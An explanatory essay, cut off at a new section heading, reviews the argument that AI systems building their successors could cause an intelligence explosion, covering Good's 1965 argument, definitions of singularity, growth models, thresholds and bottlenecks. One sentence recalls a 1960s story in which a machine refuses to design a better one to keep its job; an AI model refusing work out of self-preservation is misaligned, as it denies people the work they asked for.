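# AI Systems Designing Their Successors: The Public Evidence for an Intelligence Explosion

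## What it would mean for AI to build its own successors

AI companies use their existing models to help build the next ones. Better models can do more of that work, and one day they might do all of it, with each system designing and training its successor. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Some of them expect it to make AI progress enormously faster, an outcome long known as an "intelligence explosion". People often talk about the loop and the explosion as a single thing, but AI might be able to build its own successors without an explosion following.

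### The argument of 1965

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument for an intelligence explosion its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later quotations often omit.

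An intelligence explosion depends on repetition, with each machine building a better one. Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good left this step implicit. Good's passage also doesn't specify how fast the process would go or any limit to it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues deny that an explosion has to follow.

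Good answered some objections of his time. B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. In a science fiction story of the day, a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good thought it could improve itself instead, by acquiring new equipment. He expected that for a long time before an ultraintelligent machine arrived, people and machines working very closely together would achieve the best intellectual results. He thought it more probable than not that such a machine would arrive before 2000.

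### Where "singularity" came from

The term "singularity" has a different origin from Good's "explosion". In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity is no longer well defined, for instance because it goes to infinity. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology changing ever faster, as though human history were approaching "some essential singularity". The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge later applied the word to machines. In a January 1983 magazine column, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction under *Singularity*, he predicted intelligences greater than our own and compared their arrival to the centre of a black hole, which nobody can see into.

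Vinge connected the word "singularity" to Good in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which reprints Good's passage and credits him with having "captured the essence of the runaway". Vinge also observed that von Neumann had probably meant ordinary progress, not superhuman minds. Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) popularized the term.

By 2010 the word "singularity" had several meanings, which David Chalmers distinguished in *The Singularity*. In the loose sense, it is any period of ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the sense Chalmers preferred, it is Good's intelligence explosion, whatever its speed. In the strict sense, also called a finite-time singularity, speed and intelligence grow past every finite level before a fixed date. Chalmers illustrates the strict sense with a 1985 argument by Ray Solomonoff, which Eliezer Yudkowsky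 later put in a few lines. Suppose human-level AI designs computer chips, and each doubling of chip speed takes two years of the designers' own working time. Because the designers run on the chips, each doubling would take half as much calendar time as the one before. The first would take two years, the next one year, then six months, then three. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, never passes four years, so infinitely many doublings would fit within that time.

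News coverage uses "singularity" in the loose sense. In 2026, Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reported that both men had said we may already have passed the threshold. Musk cited AI systems breaking into outside computers and solving open mathematical problems as evidence. Neither feat involves a machine designing its successor or anything infinite.

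### Making a frontier model today

Good imagined a single machine designing its successor. Developing a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes many stages, and "building a successor" includes all of them.

Developers first decide what the next model should do better, which ideas to pursue, and how much computing hardware to commit. Researchers then test changes to the network or the training method on small models, because full-sized tests cost far too much, and estimate from the results whether the gains will hold at full size. Meanwhile, other staff assemble data by collecting and filtering text, code and images, paying experts to write worked examples, and increasingly having existing models generate practice material.

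Pretraining is the biggest single computation. Engineers run a large neural network over the data. At each point the network predicts the next fragment, and the training program adjusts billions of internal numbers to make that prediction slightly better. A frontier training run can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The resulting model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so in post-training, staff train it further on good answers and on people's ratings. For mathematics and code, they often use a method that Eryk Salvaggio describes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever patterns led to correct ones.

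Testers then evaluate what the model can do, whether it could help someone cause serious harm, and whether it behaves as the company intends. Managers decide whether to release it. The company's own staff usually get the model before customers do, so it can begin helping with its successor before the public has heard of it. After release, the company monitors the model for misuse and faults, and may restrict or withdraw it. The company considers these findings when it next chooses a direction.

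These stages fall under four verbs. *Design* means choosing the direction, running the small experiments and deciding what data the model needs. *Train* means preparing that data and carrying out pretraining and post-training. *Deploy* means using the model inside or outside the company. *Govern* means setting the standard a model must meet, judging the evaluations, monitoring the model in use, and having the authority to refuse approval. Governing has no fixed place in the sequence, because someone has to approve the expensive training run long before there is a model to evaluate.

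Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, divides model building differently, into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting them, picking the next idea). This division is useful for the technical work but leaves out most of governing. An AI system could excel at both engineering and research and still need a person's signature to start a training run. "Full successor-building" here means that AI does all four jobs and the process depends on no human step. People might still watch or offer advice, but the next model would appear even if they stopped coming to work.

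### Five claims

Arguments about AI building AI tend to slide between claims of very different strength:

1. AI helps with the work of building the next model.
2. AI does most of that work, under human direction.
3. AI does all of it, which is full successor-building.
4. Progress then accelerates by itself.
5. Capability grows without bound before a fixed date.

In 2022 an AI system found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the arithmetic on which neural networks run. People still did nearly all AI research, and Ord lists this discovery among the early, minor cases of AI contributing to it.

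AI could do most of the work of building its successors and still depend on people for the rest. In a laboratory where AI agents write all the code and run every experiment, six people might still choose which ideas get time on the large computers and judge the results. AI would do perhaps 99 per cent of the work, measured in hours, but the laboratory would stop without those six people. Anthropic describes a similar future and cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process that does not speed up limits the speed of the whole. If the human part used to take a twentieth of the total time and gets no faster, the whole process can never run more than twenty times faster, however good the agents become.

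Even if AI permanently replaces the six people and runs everything, progress may still slow down. Suppose the automated laboratory takes six months to double the efficiency of its models, so that the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If each further doubling needs three times as much research as the last, because the easy ideas have gone, the second takes nine months and the third takes thirteen and a half. If each needed only one and a half times as much, the second would take four and a half months, and the same fully automated laboratory would speed up. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, makes the general point that a system that modifies itself, and even one that gets better at improving over a few generations, need not produce sustained acceleration.

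Capability can grow at an accelerating rate forever without becoming infinite on any date. Ord gives the equation dA/dt = A log A, where A is capability and dA/dt is its growth rate. If A starts at 10, it squares over each equal interval of time, rising to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. It eventually outgrows every exponential curve, but it is still finite on every date.

The claims on the list do not follow a strict order, however. "By itself" in the fourth claim means that progress keeps speeding up even if human labour, computing hardware and other outside inputs stop growing, though people may still do some of the work. A company with a fixed research staff might therefore see self-sustaining acceleration well before AI did everything. If a company's progress sped up only because it kept buying more chips, the acceleration would not be self-sustaining.

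### The same words, defined differently

Three publications of 2026 show how much the vocabulary varies, even among people who work together. (Clark is an author of both the Anthropic essay and the paper by Chan and colleagues.)

Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". This demanding standard comes close to full successor-building, but it covers only design and training. In such a future, as Anthropic describes it, people move into oversight, validation and verification. A company could therefore meet the definition while a human committee still decided every release.

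Cunningham and colleagues build their analysis on terms other than "RSI", which they find writers use inconsistently. On some definitions, they note, almost any technology that contributes to its own improvement would qualify. Their first term, "R&D automatability", holds when AI can make technical improvements at least as good as human researchers' at the same cost. The term describes what AI is able to do, so a company could have such systems and still employ researchers because of regulation or because it was slow to change. "Self-sustaining acceleration" means that, with outside inputs fixed, the technology's growth rate is higher when its level is higher. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time.

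Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion far more modestly, as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. If AI systems achieved ten years' worth of progress in ten months and then ran into a physical limit, that would count as an intelligence explosion under this definition but not under Cunningham and colleagues'. Two forecasters who expect the same events could therefore give opposite answers about whether an explosion will happen by 2030.

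In a note connecting the two sets of terms, Chan and colleagues write that self-sustaining acceleration is necessary for an explosion in their sense, at least one driven by better software alone. It is clearly not sufficient, since growth that speeds up very slightly each year is accelerating but doesn't compress progress into a shorter time. Chan and colleagues also concede that nobody has yet found a precise way to say when an explosion has begun.

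Other definitions differ more widely. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, defines the explosion as AI building better AI, faster each time, resulting in exponential growth. The two parts of this definition fit poorly together, because exponential growth has a constant percentage rate and so does not get faster in Cunningham and colleagues' sense. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) broadly enough to include cases where people do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fade. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) arranges the terms in a chain, with RSI as the mechanism, the explosion as the process and the singularity as the end state. This arrangement suggests that each leads naturally to the next, but whether it does is in dispute.

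The "self" in recursive self-improvement (RSI) can mislead, because in ordinary practice an old model helps make a separate new one and doesn't have to rewrite itself. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the word in a structural sense, for a process that feeds back into itself, and attaches no philosophical meaning to it. The most useful definition of RSI is this broad loop, in which a better AI system is better at producing the next improvement.

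Chan and colleagues' definition of "intelligence explosion" is the better one for judging evidence. The other meaning, a runaway to infinity, describes a property of equations. Chan and colleagues rule it out in reality because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it. "Finite-time singularity" is a clear enough name for it.

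### What counts as public evidence

Public evidence is anything an outsider can read, including research papers, test results, the safety documents that companies publish with new models, company essays and filings, and surveys. Some of it deserves less weight because outsiders can't check it, such as a company's published estimate of how much faster its staff work with AI.

Much of the most relevant evidence is never made public. Chan and colleagues point out that companies first use the AI systems in question internally, and that voluntary reporting about this is patchy. In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an assessment, commissioned by Anthropic, of how much AI had sped up the company's progress. According to Salvaggio, METR reported that Anthropic had redacted the most useful evidence, so part of the basis for METR's conclusion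 is not public.

The public evidence includes growth models, which bear on whether progress would accelerate, and controlled tests and experiments with self-modifying programs, which bear on whether AI can build its successors. Company records, measurements of how quickly models are improving, accounts of who approves training and release, and surveys of researchers indicate how far this has gone and where people in the field expect it to go.

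## The classical argument and the growth models that test it

Good got from one ultraintelligent machine to an intelligence explosion in a single sentence, which leaves out several premises. Someone has to direct the machine to design a successor, or the machine has to start doing so itself. Each successor has to improve on the last by an amount that doesn't shrink toward zero, and the generations have to arrive fast enough for the gains to add up to a dramatic increase. Philosophers have debated these premises, and economists have more recently written them as equations, which makes it possible to put rough numbers on them.

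### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers set out the argument in 2010 using three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

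Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++ before too long. Each line of his argument carries the qualification "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to go ahead. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so his conclusion could come true even if years of progress are never compressed into months.

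Chalmers defends the opening premise mainly by appeal to brain emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that the simulation would be AI. The step to AI+ requires only that AI be built by a method people can improve a little further. The intelligence explosion occurs in the step to AI++, which rests on his "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

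The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements can go on forever without ever passing a limit. Gains of 10, 5, 2½ and so on, for example, never add up to more than 20. Chalmers replied that his definitions already excluded this, because each machine has to beat the last by at least some fixed amount. That answers the formal objection, but Chalmers concedes that a critic can still doubt whether such an improvement will always be possible. A fixed minimum gain also doesn't guarantee that progress speeds up. If each generation improved by only that minimum and took twice as long to build as the one before, intelligence would still pass every level eventually, but progress would keep slowing down.

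### Thorstad's five objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the growth assumptions behind the strong claim that AI's intelligence will keep accelerating until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. In one model from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad grants that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may approach the human level.

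Thorstad finds little support for the proportionality thesis, and his two criticisms of Chalmers's evidence seem right. That evidence is that a small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. First, this is one data point from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show what would happen in the hundredth round of improvement. Second, it conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

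Thorstad then gives five reasons for doubt. One is that sustained hyperbolic growth is an extraordinary claim, so it needs extraordinary evidence. His cautionary example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model projected that it would be infinite by 2026, but growth then slowed. The best reply is to defend a smaller claim. An intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense needs a large speed-up only for a limited period, and it doesn't have to produce godlike intelligence. Population growth did accelerate for a long time before it levelled off, and people at the time had to deal with the consequences.

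Another objection is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept chips improving on schedule only by using vastly more labour and capital. Bostrom had used the same chip trend to argue that intelligence gets easier to improve as it rises, but he assumed roughly constant effort, so Thorstad thinks the trend supports the opposite conclusion. Replacing the people with machines wouldn't make the problems easier. But when AI does the research, each improvement in AI also enlarges or improves the research workforce, which might then grow faster than the problems get harder.

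Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is another application of Amdahl's law. In his example, a tenth of an algorithm can't run any faster, so the whole can become at most ten times faster. A supporter of the intelligence explosion hypothesis can accept this and ask how large the part that can't be sped up is. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of human-paced progress every year.

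The fourth objection concerns physical limits. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they draw too much power, and new factories cost billions. Any route to better AI will meet limits of this kind sooner or later. Chalmers accepted this in 2010 but replied that human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits of thinking. We also can't infer from the existence of limits how fast AI will improve before reaching them, or how far above human intelligence they are.

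The last objection is the most interesting for the growth models. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponentially growing computing power produced only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Ord, writing about measurement in general, gives the best answer. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by about ten, so the same progress is linear in rating points and exponential in odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one. Whether an explosion happens depends on how much additional research a given gain in AI produces, whatever scale we use for the gain.

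But that reply leaves open how much research each gain produces. Most of Thorstad's objections are also about amounts, and you need a model to work out how large an obstacle must be to stop the acceleration.

### The loop as an equation

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less training compute to reach a given level of capability. (By one measure, the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model of 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.) The rate at which efficiency improves is

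dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

where L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ says how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many people produce twice as much; if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another. The exponent β says how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises.

If the research staff never grows, the path of growth depends on the elasticity of new improvements with respect to existing efficiency, which is 1 − β in this equation. If the elasticity is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls over time. With an elasticity of ½, for example, quadrupling A only doubles the amount added each year, so the growth rate halves. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant, which is ordinary exponential growth. If it is above 1, the growth rate rises, which is self-sustaining acceleration. With an elasticity of 1½, quadrupling A multiplies the yearly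 addition by eight, so the growth rate doubles.

In traditional industries from farming to semiconductors, the elasticity is well below 1. Historical studies of software also estimate it to be below 1 when people do all the research. An elasticity below 1 expresses Thorstad's fishing-out problem algebraically, and it explains why steady progress has needed an ever larger research effort.

AI adds a second route by which efficiency feeds back. Better algorithms, combined with training compute, produce more capable models, and more capable models help find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop. Its strength is the product of the elasticities along it, and the condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes

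(direct effect of efficiency on new improvements) + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on new improvements) > 1

In an invented example, the direct effect is 0.3, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by 2 per cent, and a 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up improvement by 0.2 per cent. The total is 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.7, so AI speeds up the work, but progress still fades if nothing else grows. If AI becomes twice as useful to research, the total rises to 0.3 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.1, and the process accelerates.

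The condition doesn't include full automation, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for acceleration. Good's argument therefore doesn't justify the word "unquestionably," even if his prediction turns out to be right.

### Fifteen per cent and nine per cent

To put real numbers into the condition, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and the compute for experiments into one quantity, research effort. They then rearrange it so that three factors must multiply to more than 1: the return to research, the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency.

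The return to research, λ/β, can be estimated from past growth. In Jones's equation, with research effort in place of labour, efficiency grows at a steady rate only if λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. So on a steady path, λ/β is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues take efficiency to have tripled each year. Staff numbers at the leading companies and the world's stock of AI chips have also roughly tripled each year. The ratio is therefore about ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. To sustain steady growth, each 1 per cent gain in efficiency has required about 1 per cent more research effort.

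They define capability as e raised to the power of a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single scale built from many benchmarks. Comparing models' scores with the compute used to train them gives an elasticity of about 6.5, which means that doubling training compute adds about 4.5 ECI points. Assuming that better algorithms work just like more compute, doubling algorithmic efficiency also adds about 4.5 points.

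The remaining factor is how much research effort one more ECI point adds. Since 1 × 6.5 × this factor has to exceed 1, the factor must exceed 1/6.5, which means each ECI point has to add more than about 15 per cent to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than that.

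Has that been happening? Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent. Cunningham and colleagues suppose that AI gave researchers no clear uplift then, and set this against a later survey in which Anthropic staff reported a fourfold uplift. The gain per point is ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9 per cent. That falls well short of 15. To have met the threshold over those 16 points, the uplift would have had to reach e^(16/6.5), which is about 12. (The percentages here compound continuously, which is why 15 per cent a point gets as far as twelvefold.)

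The calculation is useful because it shows what one would need to know, but none of its inputs is solid. The return to research is especially loose. The tripling of efficiency each year comes from a 2024 estimate for pretraining alone, and Cunningham and colleagues also list estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for the whole process of making a model. Putting those in the same formula, and leaving research effort growing threefold, changes the threshold a lot:

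| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Needed per ECI point | Needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 12-fold |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% | 9-fold |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 3-fold |

In the bottom row, a fourfold uplift would be more than enough. But research effort has probably been growing faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had risen a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in effort lowers the return, so it would be rash to conclude that the loop has already taken off. The method also assumes steady growth, which an explosion would disrupt.

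The 6.5 figure depends on treating better algorithms and more compute as interchangeable, and there is evidence against that. The evidence for the fourfold uplift is weaker still. It comes from staff's own estimates in a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. An uplift in people's own tasks also overstates the rise in total research effort, because experiments need compute as well as labour. These corrections would bring the figure below 9 per cent. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year in which AI became more useful with each release, so the latest points may have counted for more than the earlier ones.

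The same paper contains another way to estimate the missing factor. If AI labour depends on both the capability of the AI researchers and the compute used to run them, the gain per ECI point equals the value of quality relative to quantity multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. Older estimates put the relative value of quality between 0.15 and 0.3. No company publishes the budget share, but for the gain to reach 15 per cent a point, that share would have to be about half if the relative value is 0.3, and the whole budget if it is 0.15. By this method too, the threshold looks some way off, because AI labour would first have to become a very large part of a laboratory's spending.

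### What changes if AI does all the research

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated the returns to research effort, r, from the history of three subfields of AI research. Their estimates, which Chan and colleagues build on, have central values between 1.2 and 1.9. These are higher than the value of about 1 that Cunningham and colleagues give for the same ratio, λ/β, although Ho and Whitfill count only labour as the input.

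Full automation gives r its importance. If AI systems do all the research and the compute to run them is fixed, doubling their efficiency lets twice as many of them run. Research labour then rises in direct proportion to A. Replacing L with a multiple of A in Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, that is, whenever r is above 1. The two imaginary automated laboratories of the previous section fit this pattern. If each doubling takes three times as much research as the last, and λ is 1, r is about 0.6 and progress slows. If it takes one and a half times as much, r is about 1.7 and progress speeds up.

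Chan and colleagues work out how fast. Averaging over the three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so the difference is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76 per cent as long. To become ten times faster, progress has to go through about 8.5 doublings. They take 4.5 months for the first, which is roughly the current pace, and add up nine of them:

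4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After about a year and a half, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take five weeks. That would clearly be an intelligence explosion by their definition.

The average λ of 1.40 is odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. Economists usually assume that researchers get in each other's way, which keeps λ at or below 1. If λ is 1 and r keeps the same value, the time needed rises to about 23 months, so the result doesn't depend much on λ being above 1. It depends heavily on r being above 1, and the evidence for that is thin. The 90 per cent intervals for r in the three subfields are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and the first two include values at which progress would fade.

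These estimates and the 9 per cent figure mostly describe different situations, so they need not conflict. With today's figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 ECI points, which at 9 per cent a point raises research effort by nearly half. Under full automation, the same doubling is assumed to raise research effort by 100 per cent. The outcome then depends on whether r, the return to research, exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues' own estimate is about 1, and Ho and Whitfill's is above 1. The value of r therefore indicates what full automation might lead to, but not whether full automation is close or even possible.

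The starting workforce might also be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing hardware to generate about ten trillion tokens (the fragments of text a model produces) per day. On one set of research tasks, models used about half a million tokens on runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, the hardware could do about twenty million researcher-days of work every day, though the figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. This assumes that AI systems as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's, and that a researcher's day equals a fixed number of tokens, whatever ideas the researcher has.

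The estimates of r could be too high or too low. The historical data come from years in which compute grew very quickly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may be due to the added compute, which would make the estimates too high. They also leave out most improvements made after pretraining, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting authors on published papers, a crude proxy that could err in either direction. A deeper problem is that A measures efficiency. Ord says that such a model describes a "labour explosion", with more and more workers of the same quality, and does not model an explosion of intelligence. If a brilliant researcher can do things that no number of ordinary ones can, the estimates could badly understate what smarter systems would add.

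### The time between generations

Taken literally, the equation for full automation reaches infinity on a definite date whenever r is above 1. Ord shows that this comes from treating improvement as continuous, whereas real AI systems improve in steps. People or AI systems have to design a new model, train it and put it to work before it can contribute to the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

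Suppose every generation takes six months. Only a finite number of generations fits before any given date, and each makes a finite improvement, however large, so capability on that date is finite. A growth rule that would make capability infinite by some date in a continuous model instead gives growth that is faster than any exponential but always finite.

A finite-time singularity therefore needs infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the generations take 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total grows without limit and there is no singularity. If they take 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the total never exceeds two years. Solomonoff's argument about ever faster chips follows this second pattern. Ord proves that a singularity occurs exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements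 add up to an infinite one. The size of each improvement hardly matters. Adding one unit of capability per generation is enough if the generation times have a finite total, and without that even astronomical improvements don't produce a singularity.

The generation time differs from the doubling time that people usually quote. Doubling times can fall towards zero while the generation time stays at six months, because each new model is many times better than the last.

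Nobody has suggested a way to make generations arbitrarily short. Rewriting the software that gives a model its tools and instructions can take seconds, but the gains from repeating this with the same model probably run out quickly. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips might take decades. Ord thinks it quite plausible that an explosion would go through three phases. Growth would accelerate as AI took over the work and the loop shortened, settle into a very fast exponential once the loop could shorten no further, and level off as AI approached some limit on what it can do. The result rules out the strict singularity much more firmly than it rules out an explosion, and growth in the first two phases could be as disruptive as anyone fears.

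### Bottlenecks

Chan and colleagues' 17-month calculation leaves out anything that might stop research effort from turning into progress. The most serious obstacle is probably the supply of compute for experiments. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model, and 10 per cent went on final training runs. If AI provides a million researchers but no more chips, most of them may spend their time waiting to run experiments.

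How much a compute bottleneck would matter depends on whether thinking can substitute for experimenting. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), using changes in the relative price of researchers and compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe their findings as inconclusive. The answer depends on how large experiments have to be. If ideas can be tested on small models of a fixed size, better algorithms reduce the compute each test needs, and a laboratory can run more of them. If useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, that gain disappears, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and frontier runs in the same proportion. Chan and colleagues read the limited data as implying that an explosion driven by software alone isn't possible under this second assumption, but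 they think the question is open. Researchers already extrapolate from small runs to big ones with some success, and automated researchers might get better at it.

A related worry is that better algorithms need scale to pay off. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (2025) that pretraining algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at the frontier but only 1.5-fold on small models. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, helps large models far more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues show what this could mean with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute T multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithm quality A. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 2 to 10 lifts capability from 20 to 100, but raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until T also increases.

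If progress is anything like that, the historical trend is a poor guide to what would happen with fixed hardware. But progress may have taken this form because companies were buying ever more compute, so their researchers looked for methods that made good use of it. An AI told to improve itself on a fixed stock of chips would look for different methods, as university groups with small budgets already do to some extent. We don't know whether enough such methods exist.

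A shortage of data may limit progress in some fields but not others. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. For mathematics and code, developers have partly avoided this limit by letting models practise on problems with checkable answers. Much of AI research, unlike biology, also gives quick feedback, since an agent can change a training program and see whether it runs better. Researchers disagree about how much data contributed to past progress. Beren Millidge has argued that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, while a 2024 study led by Ho found that most of it made better use of the data already available, which would make a shortage less likely to limit progress. Some gains from better data, such as those from filtering out bad text, can happen only once.

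Long training runs would slow an explosion most in its later stages. In Chan and colleagues' scenario, the ninth doubling of software quality takes about two weeks, yet a frontier training run today can take three months or more. Several doublings would have to happen in the time it takes to train one model. That is possible only if most gains come from changes to existing models that take less compute, or if efficiency gains shorten training runs. Nobody has measured how large either effect could be, and Chan and colleagues say direct evidence is lacking.

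They are less worried about tasks that resist automation, citing a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and others in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research overcomes the limits those tasks impose. The result concerns what could happen in principle. It also depends on hardware improvements, so it is poor support for the software-only version of the argument.

The compute shortage might also ease as more capable models bring in revenue, which buys chips to make the models even more capable. When Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop, the total can exceed 1 even if the research loop alone doesn't. They expect the economic loop to be slower, since it requires new factories and power stations, and for now most of the money comes from investors who expect future returns, not from revenue.

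### Accelerating at some things

So far the models have treated capability as a single number. Cunningham and colleagues also consider splitting it into a narrow kind that helps improve algorithms and a broad kind that is useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow kind has to feed back into research, so algorithmic efficiency could accelerate for years, with AI systems becoming extraordinary at code and mathematics while their ability to run a hospital improved at the ordinary pace. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It wouldn't necessarily stay narrow, because a system built to do well on benchmarks might find a way of learning that works everywhere.

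Acceleration can also be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two processes that take 50 hours each, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that one a hundred times faster cuts the total from 100 hours to 50½, and any further speed-up can save at most another half hour. Gains also shrink when a process nears a natural limit. For example, code that already reaches half of a chip's theoretical performance can only double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt, and while it lasts, it would look just like the start of a much larger acceleration.

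Even a measure that does go to infinity may mean less than it seems to. Ord's example is the average time a system works before making a mistake. If the system becomes perfectly reliable at some set of tasks, that time becomes infinite, but its success rate on those tasks has only reached 100%, and it might still be hopeless at everything else.

### What the equations leave open

The models show that an explosion is possible even with diminishing returns, and that full automation does not guarantee one. They are much less help in predicting whether one will happen. Ord points out that a true singularity depends on how growth behaves all the way up, so no measurement over a limited range can confirm it or rule it out. For example, if some measure of intelligence grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after, and continued in this pattern forever, its growth would keep accelerating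 but it would still be finite on every date. An elasticity above 1 over the range we can observe is some evidence that acceleration will continue, and one below 1 is some evidence against it, but the current estimates are too rough to say with confidence whether it is above or below 1.

Another limitation, Chan and colleagues note, is that economists have checked the equations only against growth of a few per cent a year, and nobody knows how the equations behave when millions of extra researchers are added at once.

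The growth models also assume full automation. Replacing human labour with a multiple of A supposes that AI can already choose the research direction, run the experiments and judge the results as well as people do. The models leave out deployment and governance, and Jones's equation has no term for the delays these can cause. If a company's board took three months to approve each new AI model, each generation would take at least three months, however quickly the machines worked.

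## Tests of AI on research tasks with a fixed goal

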